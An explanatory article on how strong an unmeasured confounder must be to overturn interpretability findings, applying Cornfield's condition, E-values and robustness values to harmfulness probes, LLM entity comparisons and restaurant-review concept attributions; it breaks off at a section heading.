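# How strong would a hidden concept need to be to overturn an interpretability finding?

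## What a hidden concept can do to an interpretability finding

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a trained artificial intelligence model between its input and its output. An interpretability finding usually names a concept, called the target concept. For example, a finding might be that a language model represents whether a statement is true, or that its output depends on how polite a request is. Other concepts tend to vary along with the target, in the data or inside the model, and if one of them also affects what the researchers measured, it can produce the same result on its own. If nobody has measured that other concept, it is a hidden concept, and statisticians call the distortion it causes confounding. Epidemiologists and econometricians routinely calculate how strong an unmeasured factor would have to be to change the conclusion, which they call sensitivity analysis.

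A classifier that seems to detect a language model's representation of harmfulness may instead be responding to how requests are phrased. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones using only a language model's internal state. The classifiers were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same datasets. The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite the harmful prompts to remove the harm but keep the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a collection of harmful prompts called AdvBench, accuracy fell from 99.5% to 20.6%, because the classifier flagged 79.4% of the harmless rewrites as harmful. When GPT-4o reworded these rewrites to remove the original phrasing, accuracy rose to 96.0%.

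Removing the harm lowered the share of flagged prompts by about 20 percentage points, and removing the phrasing lowered it by another 75. Those 75 points may include the effects of other changes GPT-4o made while paraphrasing. A classifier that only counted words and word pairs, with no access to the model, also scored above 95% on most of the original datasets, so word counts could easily substitute for harmfulness in that data.

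### Activations, probes, attributions and interventions

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every piece of the text, using the activations from the layer before. A probe is a small classifier that uses activations to predict whether some concept is present. Most probes are linear, meaning they compute a weighted sum of the activations and compare it with a cut-off. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and researchers often treat that direction as the model's representation of the concept.

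Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that researchers train the probe separately, on a finished model, so its accuracy is evidence of what information the activations hold but doesn't show whether the model uses it. In one set of experiments he reviews, probes learned to predict a linguistic property even from models trained on a task where that property was of no use.

A concept attribution instead estimates how much a concept in the input changes the model's output, for instance by comparing inputs that contain the concept with inputs that lack it. In an intervention, the researcher alters the model's activations directly, then lets the rest of the computation run. Activation patching replaces some of the activations with their values from another input, while other interventions delete information from them. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language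 Modeling Loss* (2026) describes how Elazar and colleagues located a concept's direction with a probe, removed it from the activations and measured how much the model's performance changed.

### Three claims and the path that confounds each

The harmfulness probe supports a claim that a score measures a concept. The supposed cause is the presence of the concept in the input, and the outcome is the score. The confounding path runs through the dataset. Harmful prompts came from one source and harmless prompts from another, and the two sources phrased their prompts differently. Those differences in phrasing affect the activations, which raises or lowers the score. The probe's weights were also learned from this dataset, so the hidden concept influences both the probe itself and the scores it gives, a complication that medicine mostly lacks.

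Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, measured how accurate a probe can be using such substitutes alone. They tested 148 everyday concepts in an image classifier. For each concept, such as horses, they trained an ordinary probe, collected horse-free pictures that it mistook for horses, and trained a second probe using only those pictures as positive examples. Across all the concepts, the ordinary probes averaged 81% accuracy and the second probes 74%. Guessing gives 50%, so the second probes achieved 24 of the ordinary probes' 31 points above chance.

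Other experiments support this. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) compared methods for recovering known concepts and found that probes did best by far, but their performance dropped sharply once two concepts correlated at 0.9. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced a probe for reasoning back to earlier parts of the model and found an odd substitute, a component that responds to either-or wording such as "formal or casual" regardless of the question's topic. This component was only a small part of the probe's signal, though, and the probe was hard to explain by any method.

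Concept attributions support a different claim, that the model's output depends on a concept in the input. Suppose a model predicts star ratings from restaurant reviews, and its ratings are higher when the review praises the service. The supposed cause is praise of the service, and the outcome is the predicted rating. But diners who enjoyed their evening tend to praise the food too, so a model that responded only to remarks about food would show the same pattern. Measuring praise of the service more accurately would not rule this out, because the diner's evening would still affect both sets of remarks, and the remarks about food could still affect the rating.

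A hidden concept can also undermine a claim that an internal direction drives behaviour. The supposed cause is the value of the activations along that direction, and the outcome is something the model does, such as refusing a request. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability claims need explicit causal assumptions, and they use refusal as their worked example. If we know only that activations at some layer predict refusal, an earlier layer may encode another concept that affects both, even though neither affects the other. Intervening on the direction removes the earlier layer's effect on the activations along it, because the experimenter now sets their value. The intervention can still leave doubt about whether the direction represents the concept it is named after.

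### The dispute over smoking

The question of how strong a hidden factor must be comes from an argument about cigarettes. Around 1950, the British researchers Austin Bradford Hill and Richard Doll questioned about 1,500 hospital patients with lung cancer and a similar number with other illnesses, and found that cigarette smokers were more common among the cancer patients. Other teams repeated the comparison. The statistician Ronald Fisher read that nineteen investigations agreed with Hill, but in *Cigarettes, Cancer, and Statistics* (1958) he dismissed them as "mere repetitions of evidence of the same kind".

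Fisher reasoned that when two things go together, the first may cause the second, the second may cause the first, or something else may cause both. Assigning the first at random rules out the last two possibilities, because chance alone then determines who gets it. Researchers couldn't randomly assign people to smoke, so a common cause remained possible. Fisher's preferred candidate was the genotype, since some people might inherit both a taste for cigarettes and a tendency to lung cancer.

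The remark about repetitions relies on the distinction between sampling error and confounding. Sampling error is the gap between a result and what the same procedure would give with unlimited data, and it shrinks as data accumulate. If a probe flags 79% of a sample of 100 prompts, the standard error of that figure is √(0.79 × 0.21 / 100), or about 4 percentage points. With 10,000 prompts, it is about 0.4 percentage points. Confounding is a gap between what the procedure would give with unlimited data and the quantity the researcher wanted to know. More data of the same kind do not reduce this gap, and the narrower margin of error may make the wrong number look more trustworthy. A test on held-out prompts from the same dataset is a repetition in Fisher's sense, so it would have kept confirming the 99.5% however often researchers ran it.

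### Cornfield's condition

A year later, Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues replied in *Smoking and lung cancer* (1959). They could not show that no common cause existed, so they worked out how strong one would have to be to explain the link between smoking and lung cancer. Their proof is in an appendix, which Schield (1999) reprints in *Simpson's Paradox and Cornfield's Conditions*.

Suppose that smoking has no effect on lung cancer, and that all the risk depends on a hidden factor which a person either has or lacks. Let r₁ be the cancer rate among people with the factor and r₂ the lower rate among people without it. Let p₁ be the share of smokers who have the factor, and p₂ the smaller share of non-smokers who have it. The cancer rates an investigator would see are then

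smokers: R₁ = p₁r₁ + (1 − p₁)r₂ = r₂ + p₁(r₁ − r₂)

non-smokers: R₂ = p₂r₁ + (1 − p₂)r₂ = r₂ + p₂(r₁ − r₂)

The observed risk ratio is R₁/R₂. Without the r₂ at the front of both expressions, it would be p₁/p₂. Adding the same positive amount to the top and bottom of a fraction greater than one brings it closer to one, so R₁/R₂ can never exceed p₁/p₂. The factor must therefore be more common among smokers than nonsmokers by at least the same ratio as cancer is.

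In the studies, smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers. To explain all of that difference, a hidden factor must be at least nine times as common among smokers. If 10% of non-smokers have the factor, at least 90% of smokers must have it. If 12% of non-smokers have it, the required share of smokers is 108%, which is impossible. So a factor that more than one in nine non-smokers have can't explain the whole difference, however much it raises the risk of cancer.

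The factor must also multiply the risk of cancer by at least nine, a condition that *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions* (2015) credits to Schlesselman. The rate among smokers is an average of r₁ and r₂, so it cannot be above r₁, and the rate among non-smokers cannot be below r₂. A factor can meet both conditions and still be too weak to explain the ninefold ratio. If 45% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers have a factor that multiplies the risk by nine, then with r₂ set to 1, smokers have a rate of 0.45 × 9 + 0.55 = 4.6 and non-smokers 0.05 × 9 + 0.95 = 1.4, a ratio of only 3.3. A later measure, the E-value, expresses the joint requirement as a single number.

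Cornfield's inequality is still used, sometimes in a looser form. *The impossible confounder*, a 2025 analysis of COVID-19 vaccine effectiveness, requires only that the product of the two strengths be at least the observed ratio. A factor that is three times as common among smokers and triples the risk would meet that requirement for an observed ratio of nine, although under Cornfield's inequality it could produce a ratio of at most three.

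Many interpretability results are differences rather than ratios, and for these the same algebra gives R₁ − R₂ = (r₁ − r₂)(p₁ − p₂). Cornfield and colleagues wrote that this led to no useful conclusion about p₁ − p₂, but Schield disagrees. Neither difference on the right can exceed one, so each must be at least as large as the observed difference. For a rare disease the observed difference is tiny, so almost any hidden factor meets this bound. When a probe flags most prompts of one kind and few of the other, the observed difference is large, and a hidden concept has to meet a much stricter bound. *Generalized Cornfield conditions for the risk difference* (Ding and VanderWeele, 2014) extends such bounds to hidden factors with more than two values. For outcomes on a continuous scale, econometricians tend to use partial R², the share of the remaining variance that one more variable explains.

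### A threshold without a probability

Cornfield's argument gives a threshold but doesn't estimate how likely it is that a factor of that strength exists. The 1959 paper needed a separate judgement for that. According to *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality* (Zwahlen, 2009), the team argued that nobody could suggest a candidate and that the odds of finding one later seemed very small. In a commentary that Schield excerpts, the epidemiologist J. P. Vandenbroucke points out that a ratio of nine makes likely candidates hard to think of but does not prove that there are none.

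Schield reports that in Fisher's data, 51% of fraternal twin pairs differed in their smoking habits, versus 24% of identical pairs. He compares this ratio of about two with the required nine. The comparison is loose because twin data can show that genes influence smoking, but not how much more common any given genotype is among smokers.

Geneticists later found a better candidate, a stretch of chromosome 15 linked to both smoking and lung cancer. *Bridging the clinical gaps* gives its odds ratio with smoking behaviour as 1.33. *Chromosome 15q25 (CHRNA3-CHRNA5) Variation Impacts Indirectly on Lung Cancer Risk* puts its odds ratio with lung cancer at about 1.3 in smokers, with no significant association in people who never smoked. An odds ratio is not quite the quantity in Cornfield's condition, but 1.33 is far below nine. A combination of many genes could be more strongly linked than this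 one region, but the rapid rise in lung cancer is better evidence against that possibility. *Causation, mediation and explanation* holds that this rise effectively refuted Fisher's hypothesis, and a population's genes do not change that fast.

We can apply the same test to the harmfulness probe, although Wang and colleagues did not. If the probe was equally accurate on harmful and harmless prompts, it flagged 99.5% of the harmful ones and 0.5% of the harmless ones, a ratio of 199 and a difference of 99 points. Phrasing alone is too weak to fully explain this. Among harmless requests, the probe flagged 79.4% with the original phrasing and 4.0% without it, a ratio of about 20 and a difference of about 75 points. Something else that was removed along with the bomb must account for part of the result, and it may be the harm.

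The hidden concept may also be vocabulary. On harmless questions with alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process", Wang and colleagues found false alarm rates of 40 to 80%. Phrasing and vocabulary, treated together as one hidden concept, could therefore still explain the whole result. The other half of Cornfield's condition, that the hidden concept be much more common in one group than in the other, is easier to meet here than it was for Fisher. It is hard to imagine a trait nine times as common among smokers as among other people, but when researchers assemble a dataset from two unrelated sources, a turn of phrase can easily be two hundred times as common in one half as in the other.

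## Surface cues in language models' comparisons, tested with the E-value

A language model asked which of two rivers is longer may compare the lengths it learned in training, or it may pick the more famous river or the one the question mentions first. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) estimated how much each of these cues changes a model's accuracy, which is a kind of concept attribution. They then calculated how strong a hidden concept would have to be to explain each estimate, which few interpretability researchers do. Their measure, the E-value, suits some of the cues much better than others.

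### Ten kinds of entity and four features

The team took popular entities of ten kinds from Wikidata, a public database, along with a true value for each. They paired every entity with two random partners, one from the lower-valued half and one from the higher-valued half, so that the pairs included both near-ties and easy comparisons.

They tested ten models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2, Qwen3 and Mistral families, with between 1 and 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Each pair appeared in twelve prompts. They used three wordings to ask for the larger entity and three to ask for the smaller, and presented the entities in both orders for each wording. In separate prompts, they asked the model for each entity's value. Ranking the entities by these values gave the right answer considerably more often than asking the model to compare them directly, so the models were not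 simply comparing the values.

Lehmann and colleagues described each prompt with four yes-or-no features:

- Popularity is present if the truly larger entity is also the more popular one, judged by page views.
- Order is present if the larger entity comes first in the prompt.
- Co-occurrence is present if the larger entity's name has the stronger association with words like "longest", as opposed to "shortest", in a standard set of word embeddings (lists of numbers that reflect which words appear in similar contexts).
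- Internal knowledge is present if the model's own extracted values put the two entities in the right order.

Popular entities tend to be larger, so a model that compared the true values would often seem to rely on popularity. The table shows how often each cue pointed to the larger entity in Lehmann and colleagues' data. Atoms are the exception, because the famous elements, such as hydrogen and carbon, are light.

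| Entities | Attribute | Number | Popularity points to the larger | Co-occurrence points to the larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atoms | Atomic number | 118 | 24% | 50% |
| Buildings | Height | 1,000 | 50% | 55% |
| Cities | Population | 1,000 | 63% | 61% |
| Countries | Population | 196 | 68% | 68% |
| Mountains | Elevation | 997 | 56% | 52% |
| Peppers | Scoville heat units | 45 | 61% | 58% |
| People | Social media followers | 999 | 58% | 52% |
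| Rivers | Length | 999 | 61% | 54% |
| Stadiums | Capacity | 999 | 65% | 51% |
| Universities | Enrolled students | 1,000 | 61% | 55% |

To separate the cues, the team built a balanced subset. Four yes-or-no features make 16 combinations, or cells. For each wording of the question, they found the cell with the fewest prompts and drew that many from every other cell. In the resulting subset, each feature is present in half the prompts, whatever the values of the other three. Balancing can discard most of the prompts. For Qwen3-1.7B, 10,560 of the 21,120 prompts about buildings remained, but for OLMo2-1B, only 84 of the 19,152 prompts about people did.

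They then divided a model's accuracy when a feature was present by its accuracy when the feature was absent. This risk ratio was highest for order, at almost 2 in Qwen3-1.7B. It reached about 1.5 for internal knowledge in the largest models, and was about 1.1 to 1.25 for popularity and 1.05 to 1.15 for co-occurrence. The E-values were 3.28 for order in Qwen3-1.7B, above 2 for internal knowledge in larger models, and about 1.1 to 1.6 for popularity and co-occurrence.

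### From the bounding factor to the E-value

*Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions* gives the formula behind the E-value and proves it for hidden factors of any kind, including several at once. The algebra Cornfield used in his work on smoking is enough to derive the formula for a factor that is either present or absent.

Suppose that the cue has no effect at all. Let a be the number of times more common the hidden factor is when the cue is present, and b the number of times it multiplies the probability of the outcome. If a share p of the prompts with the cue have the hidden factor, then a share p/a of the prompts without the cue have it. Setting the outcome's probability without the factor to one unit, the observed risk ratio is

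[1 + p(b − 1)] / [1 + (p/a)(b − 1)]

This ratio grows as p grows, so it is largest when p = 1 and every prompt with the cue has the hidden factor. It then equals

B = b / [1 + (b − 1)/a] = ab / (a + b − 1)

B is the bounding factor, the largest risk ratio that a hidden factor with strengths a and b can create by itself. Dividing an observed ratio by B gives the smallest true ratio that could remain after accounting for such a factor. If a hidden factor is nine times as common among smokers and multiplies their cancer risk by nine, B is 81/17, or about 4.8.

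If a hidden concept is three times as common when the cue is present (a = 3) and doubles accuracy (b = 2), then B = 6/4 = 1.5, so the concept could fully explain a risk ratio of 1.5. If the observed ratio were 1.8, a ratio of at least 1.8/1.5 = 1.2 would remain.

There are many such pairs of strengths for any observed ratio. VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, proposed reporting the pair in which the two are equal, and called their common value the E-value. Setting a = b and B = RR, where RR is the observed risk ratio, gives a²/(2a − 1) = RR, or a² − 2RR·a + RR = 0. One solution of this equation is below 1, which a strength cannot be. The other is

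E-value = RR + √(RR(RR − 1))

In one of their examples, babies fed only formula were 3.9 times as likely to die of a respiratory infection as babies fed only breast milk. The E-value is 3.9 + √(3.9 × 2.9), or about 7.3. To allow for sampling error, they recommend also calculating an E-value for the confidence limit nearest to 1. Here that limit was 1.8, which gives an E-value of 3.0.

To explain away a risk ratio, the larger of the two strengths must reach the E-value, but the smaller only has to exceed the risk ratio itself, as in Cornfield's condition. Lehmann and colleagues describe the E-value as a minimum for both strengths, which is slightly too strict. For example, a risk ratio of 1.5 has an E-value of 2.37, but a = 3 and b = 2 can also explain that risk ratio, although b is below 2.37.

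The paper's figures are also slightly inconsistent with the formula. A popularity ratio of 1.25 gives an E-value of 1.25 + √(1.25 × 0.25) = 1.81, but the paper's stated range stops at 1.6. The strongest popularity effects are therefore either a little weaker than 1.25 or a little more robust than the stated E-values suggest.

### Why mention order has no confounder

A hidden concept can confound mention order only if it is more common in one order than in the other. Lehmann and colleagues presented every pair in both orders. The entities' fame, the length of their names, the gap between their values and everything else about the pair are therefore the same in each order, so a = 1. The bounding factor is then (1 × b)/(1 + b − 1) = 1, however large b is. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also tested every pair in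 both orders, so that anything particular to an entity would cancel out.

Popularity, co-occurrence and internal knowledge don't depend on the order of the names. Reversing a prompt moves it to the cell where only order differs, so the two cells start out with the same pairs. The balanced subset leaves out many prompts, which could in principle have undone this, but the team drew equally from both cells. The draws may still contain different pairs by chance, which is sampling error rather than confounding.

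For Qwen3-1.7B, 5,280 building prompts remained in each order. If half of all pairs have some hidden property, and we treat the prompts as independent, the difference between the two orders in the share of prompts with that property has a standard error of √(2 × 0.25/5,280), or about 1 percentage point. Suppose the difference is twice that, with 51% in one order and 49% in the other. Then a is 51/49, or about 1.04. Since B can never exceed a, the property could create a ratio of at most about 1.04, while the observed ratio was almost 2.

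The E-value does not account for bias from dropped prompts or for noise in small subsets. The team dropped prompts to which a model gave no usable answer, and the order of the names may affect how often that happens. Qwen3-1.7B almost always gave a usable answer, but Mistral-7B failed to in 5.5% of comparisons on average and in 14.4% on its worst dataset. Noise is a concern because some subsets retained few prompts. Some totals, such as 90 and 78, are not multiples of 16, so the cells cannot all have held the same number of prompts. The direction of the order effect can also reverse between questions about the larger and the smaller entity. The team therefore reported whichever of the ratio and its inverse was above 1, so chance alone would push the measure above 1.

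The E-value of 3.28 is therefore correctly calculated for a ratio of about 1.94, but it understates how well the design protects this finding from confounding. Lehmann and colleagues provide further evidence by rerunning prompts in which the model's answer matched both its own extracted values and a simple predictor that used only the surface cues. They swapped the two names and changed nothing else. Smaller and mid-sized models often switched to the predictor's new answer. In almost every model, about 30% of the answers stayed the same even though the predictor's answer had changed.

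### The ceiling that baseline accuracy sets

The risk ratio for lung cancer can easily reach nine because the disease is rare. Correct answers are common, which limits how large their risk ratio can be. If a model is right 80% of the time without a cue, even perfect accuracy with the cue gives a ratio of only 1/0.8 = 1.25. In general, the risk ratio cannot exceed one divided by the accuracy without the cue, which also limits the E-value. Lehmann and colleagues did not calculate that limit, but it follows from the formula. At a baseline accuracy of 50%, the E-value cannot exceed 2 + √(2 × 1) = 3.41.

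| Accuracy without the cue | Highest possible risk ratio | Highest possible E-value | E-value if the cue adds 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.00 | 3.41 | 1.69 |
| 60% | 1.67 | 2.72 | 1.61 |
| 70% | 1.43 | 2.21 | 1.55 |
| 80% | 1.25 | 1.81 | 1.50 |
| 90% | 1.11 | 1.46 | 1.46 |

A cue that adds 10 points to accuracy thus has a lower E-value in a more accurate model. In the last row, the cue removes every error, but its E-value is only 1.46. Lehmann and colleagues recognise this problem for risk ratios, which they write as 1 + (gain in accuracy / baseline accuracy), and warn readers not to compare them between models. The E-value is a transformation of the risk ratio, so the warning should apply to it as well. Yet they describe order as especially robust in smaller models and internal knowledge as comparatively robust in larger ones, a pattern that may come partly from differences in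 baseline accuracy.

The E-value also depends on whether we count correct answers or errors. Suppose a cue raises accuracy from 80% to 90%. The risk ratio for a correct answer is 1.125, which gives an E-value of 1.50. The same cue halves the errors, from 20% to 10%, so the risk ratio for an error is 0.5. VanderWeele and Ding invert ratios below 1 before applying the formula, so 0.5 becomes 2 and the E-value is 3.41. The two E-values are consistent because each measures the hidden concept's effect on a different outcome, but readers may get a very different idea of how fragile the finding is if they see only one.

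When the outcome is common, VanderWeele and Ding suggest using the square root of the odds ratio in place of the risk ratio. In this example, the odds of a correct answer rise from 4 to 9, so the odds ratio is 2.25 and its square root is 1.5. The approximate E-value is therefore 2.37, whether we count successes or errors.

### Whether a hidden factor of equal strength can exist

Sjölander (2020) proves in *A note on a sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding* that a hidden factor as strong as the E-value describes is always logically possible. Even if a model is right half the time overall, such a factor can multiply its accuracy by 3.41 without exceeding the ceiling, because the factor's strength b compares accuracy with and without it. Accuracy without the factor can be far below the baseline, which averages over both cases.

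In his proof, he constructs the factor so that every prompt with the cue has it, as does a share 1/a of the prompts without the cue. Accuracy on prompts with the factor equals the observed accuracy with the cue, and accuracy on the rest is that value divided by b. Neither accuracy can exceed 100%, because the observed accuracy with the cue doesn't.

To apply this construction to order in Qwen3-1.7B, we need the model's accuracy in each order. Lehmann and colleagues report that the smallest models were barely better than chance overall, so we assume 72.5% in the favourable order and 37.5% in the other. The average is then 55% and the ratio 1.93, close to the observed one. With a and b both at 3.28, accuracy without the hidden factor must be 72.5/3.28, or about 22%. As a check, 30.5% of the prompts in the unfavourable order would have the factor, and 0.305 × 72.5 + 0.695 × 22.1 gives 37.5.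 The design excludes such a factor for order, but the example shows what an E-value of 3.28 implies when guessing between two options gives 50%: the factor's absence would have to lead the model to the wrong answer most of the time.

A weaker hidden factor could explain away a weaker cue. Suppose accuracy is 69% when popularity points to the larger entity and 60% when it doesn't. The ratio is 1.15 and the E-value 1.57, so accuracy without the hidden factor must be 69/1.57, or 44%, which is still slightly below chance. A misleading cue could easily push accuracy that low, but a property that only makes some questions harder could not. If we require accuracy of at least 50% without the factor, b falls to 69/50 = 1.38, and in this construction a must rise to 1.15 × 0.38/(1.38 − 1.15) = 1.9. The hidden factor would then have to be nearly twice as common among pairs where popularity points to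 the larger entity as among the other pairs.

### Candidates behind popularity, co-occurrence and internal knowledge

Unlike order, the other three features are properties of the pairs themselves, and nobody could assign them. A hidden concept can therefore confound their effects, which makes the E-value informative. A hidden concept would need only modest strength to explain away the effects of popularity and co-occurrence. VanderWeele and Ding discuss a link between breastfeeding and childhood leukaemia with a ratio of 0.80. This is the inverse of 1.25, so the link is the same size as the strongest popularity effects. They conclude that comparatively weak confounding could explain it.

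One candidate is the gap between the two true values, which the team measured but did not balance. A wide gap makes a comparison easier. If popularity tends to agree with size, wide gaps should also be more common among the pairs where it does. If the two follow a joint bell curve and agree in 63% of pairs, as they do for cities, a gap wider than the median is about 1.4 times as common among those pairs (56% against 40%). If wide gaps also raise accuracy from 55% to 75%, then b is 1.36 and B = 1.4 × 1.36/(1.4 + 1.36 − 1) = 1.08. That would be enough to explain a ratio of 1.05, near the bottom of the range for co-occurrence, but not the popularity ratios of 1.15 and above. Dividing the gaps into more than two groups might explain more.

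The effects of the measured cues provide another benchmark for a hidden concept. By Cornfield's condition, a concept that affects accuracy about as much as co-occurrence does, by a ratio of at most 1.15, could not explain a popularity ratio of 1.25, however closely it tracked popularity. A concept with an effect of about 1.5, similar to that of internal knowledge, could explain it if the concept were at least 1.25 × 0.5/(1.5 − 1.25) = 2.5 times as common when popularity points to the right answer as when it does not.

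The gap between the values is a more serious rival explanation for the internal-knowledge finding. A small error easily reverses the order of two extracted values that are nearly tied, so the pairs that a model ranks correctly must include many more wide gaps. But if the model does at least as well as guessing on narrow gaps, wide gaps can at most double its accuracy, from 50% to 100%. With b = 2, explaining a ratio of 1.5 takes a = 3, as in the worked case above. So wide gaps would have to be at least three times as common among the correctly ranked pairs and make every answer right. The internal-knowledge finding in the largest models is therefore harder to explain away than the popularity finding, though Lehmann and colleagues also found that these models follow their extracted values mostly when those values are far apart.

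The Wikipedia page views that Lehmann and colleagues used to measure popularity may stand in for how often an entity appears in the training text. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) counted how often each entity appears in the open training text of the OLMo models. These counts correlated strongly with popularity on Wikipedia, and the models' own judgements of popularity followed the counts more closely than they followed the Wikipedia data. If so, the models would still be taking a shortcut, but it would be based on how often a name appeared in training rather than on how famous the entity is.

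Chan and colleagues tested this by changing the training data. They trained small models from scratch and found that, early in training, the models tended to choose the entity that had appeared more often in their data. This tendency became much weaker when they evened out how often each country appeared in the natural text, and it nearly disappeared when they also evened out the synthetic practice questions. The experiment shows that training frequency has an effect, at least in models of 163 million parameters, whereas an E-value can only indicate how strong that effect would need to be to overturn a finding. They caution that evening out the mentions also changed which subjects the text covered, and they did not separate the two changes.

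## Restaurant reviews with one concept left out, tested with partial R²

The E-value suits a binary outcome, such as whether an answer is correct. Many concept attributions instead concern an output on a scale, such as the star rating a model predicts from a restaurant review. Researchers usually estimate these effects by regression, and econometricians have worked out how strong an omitted variable must be to overturn a regression coefficient. Restaurant reviews are a good test of their method because one dataset includes reviews edited by people, which show how much each concept changes a model's output.

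### Reviews edited one concept at a time

For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) took 2,299 reviews of 1,084 restaurants from the booking site OpenTable and asked crowdworkers to rewrite each one as if a single aspect of the meal had been different. The aspects were food, service, noise and ambiance, and a review could be positive or negative about each of them or not mention it. A worker might make a rude waiter friendly, for instance, or remove him from the review. The originals and edits together came to 15,089 texts. Five workers then labelled every text for each aspect, and five gave it a star rating. In 99% of the edits, the majority label matched what the editor had been asked to do.

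When two versions of a review differ in only one label, the difference between the model's predictions for them directly measures that concept's effect. The team trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict the star ratings. Changing the food from negative to positive raised BERT's prediction by 1.90 stars on average, compared with 1.42 for service, 1.27 for ambiance and 0.75 for noise. Human raters responded about as strongly as BERT to food (1.84) and noise (0.72), but less strongly to service (0.98) and ambiance (0.93). Many workers rewrote much of the text when editing a review, so they may have changed its tone too.

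### Errors with one or two concepts hidden

Most researchers have no edited reviews and must estimate a concept's effect from labels and outputs. Gao and Chen (2024), in *MCCE*, used the dataset to test what happens when some of the labels are missing. They trained three models to predict the ratings, then withheld one of the four concepts from the methods used to explain them, while the models still read the full text. They repeated this for each concept and then for every pair.

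Each method had to predict how an edit would change the model's scores for the five possible ratings. The error is the distance between the predicted change and the actual one. Gao and Chen compared four methods:

- Matching takes a different real review that has the desired labels and subtracts the model's outputs for the two reviews.
- The S-Learner fits a simple regression that predicts the model's output from the concept labels, then changes one label.
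- The Causal Proxy Model trains on pairs of original and edited reviews to imitate the model's output after an edit.
- MCCE, their own method, adds "pseudo-concepts", which are extra variables computed from the model's internal state, to the labels in the regression.

| Model | Concepts hidden | Matching | S-Learner | Causal Proxy Model | MCCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | One | 1.52 | 1.10 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
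| BERT | Two | 1.52 | 1.29 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| RoBERTa | One | 1.48 | 1.15 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| RoBERTa | Two | 1.48 | 1.30 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3 | One | 1.32 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3 | Two | 1.32 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

Hiding a second concept raised the S-Learner's error by 17% for BERT, 13% for RoBERTa and 6% for Llama 3. The table has no row for zero hidden concepts, so the effect of hiding the first is unknown. Matching did worst in this test, although Abraham and colleagues had found it the best method overall.

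MCCE did better on a measure that considers only the direction of the predicted change. With two concepts hidden, its error for BERT was 0.56, compared with 0.60 for the Causal Proxy Model and 0.64 for the S-Learner. Some figures for this measure may have been copied incorrectly. With one concept hidden, three of the four errors for Llama 3 are identical to RoBERTa's. Llama 3's error for the matching method also changes from 0.64 to 0.72 when a second concept is hidden, although that method's error is otherwise the same for one and two hidden concepts.

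### From omitted-variable bias to the robustness value

An average error doesn't show whether a hidden concept could overturn a particular finding. In *Making sense of sensitivity*, Cinelli and Hazlett (2020) show how to calculate this for a regression coefficient. They start with the textbook formula for omitted variable bias, which they summarise as impact times imbalance. Impact is how much the outcome differs with the omitted variable, with everything else in the regression held equal. Imbalance is how much the omitted variable differs with the supposed cause.

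Suppose nobody had labelled food in the restaurant reviews, and 80% of the reviews that praise the service also praise the food, compared with 40% of those that criticise the service. The rest criticise the food. These shares are invented, but the effect sizes come from BERT. The imbalance is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 and the impact of food is 1.90 stars, so the bias is 0.4 × 1.90 = 0.76 stars. Comparing reviews with good and bad service would then suggest that service has an effect of 1.42 + 0.76 = 2.18 stars.

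This calculation needs a unit for the omitted variable, and a concept that nobody has named has no unit. Cinelli and Hazlett therefore express both strengths as partial R², which always lies between 0 and 1. Let D be the target concept and Y the model's output. Let u be the share of the variance in D, after accounting for the measured concepts, that the hidden concept explains. Let v be the share of the variance in Y that it explains after accounting for the measured concepts and D. The size of the bias is then

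|bias| = √(v × u / (1 − u)) × s(Y) / s(D)

where s(Y) and s(D) are the standard deviations of what remains of Y and D after the same adjustments. The formula does not require the true causes to be linear. As Freidling and Zhao (2023), in *Optimization-based Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding using Partial Correlations*, point out, it follows from the definitions of regression and partial R² alone. A regression coefficient may still be a poor summary of a curved effect, and there are related bounds that do not use a linear model.

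The estimate itself equals f × s(Y)/s(D), where f is the size of its t-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) over the square root of the degrees of freedom (roughly the number of texts). The bias therefore cancels the whole estimate when v × u/(1 − u) = f². Cinelli and Hazlett's robustness value, RV, is the solution when the two strengths are equal. Setting u = v = RV gives RV² + f² × RV − f² = 0, so

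RV = ½(√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²)

If both partial R² values are below RV, the hidden concept cannot reduce the estimate to zero. If only one is below RV, whether the concept can do so depends on the size of the other. In their main example, Cinelli and Hazlett test whether being injured in attacks on Darfur villages changed people's attitudes to peace. With t = 4.18 and 783 degrees of freedom, f is 0.149 and RV is 0.139. A hidden factor that explained 13.9% of the remaining variance in both injury and attitudes could account for the whole association.

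### Why a large sample does not help

Gao and Chen don't report t-statistics, so suppose that a regression on 10,000 texts gives a concept a t-statistic of 20. By the usual standards of significance, this is overwhelming evidence. But f is only 20/100 = 0.2, and

RV = ½(√(0.0016 + 0.16) − 0.04) = 0.18

A hidden concept that explained 18% of the remaining variance on each side would remove the effect entirely. The same t-statistic would give an RV of 0.58 with 500 texts and 0.02 with a million. A t-statistic grows with the square root of the sample size while f does not, so a t of 20 from a million texts indicates an effect that is tiny but very precisely measured.

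Cinelli and Hazlett also define a robustness value for statistical significance, computed by subtracting the usual threshold, here 1.96/100, from f before applying the formula. In this example, that lowers RV only from 0.18 to 0.16. Freidling and Zhao warn that confidence intervals of this kind can be unreliable when a researcher also estimates the limits on the hidden factor from the same data. In their simulations, intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time did so only 50% of the time in one setting and more than 98% in another. They recommend resampling the data instead.

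### A finding can keep its sign and still be mostly spurious

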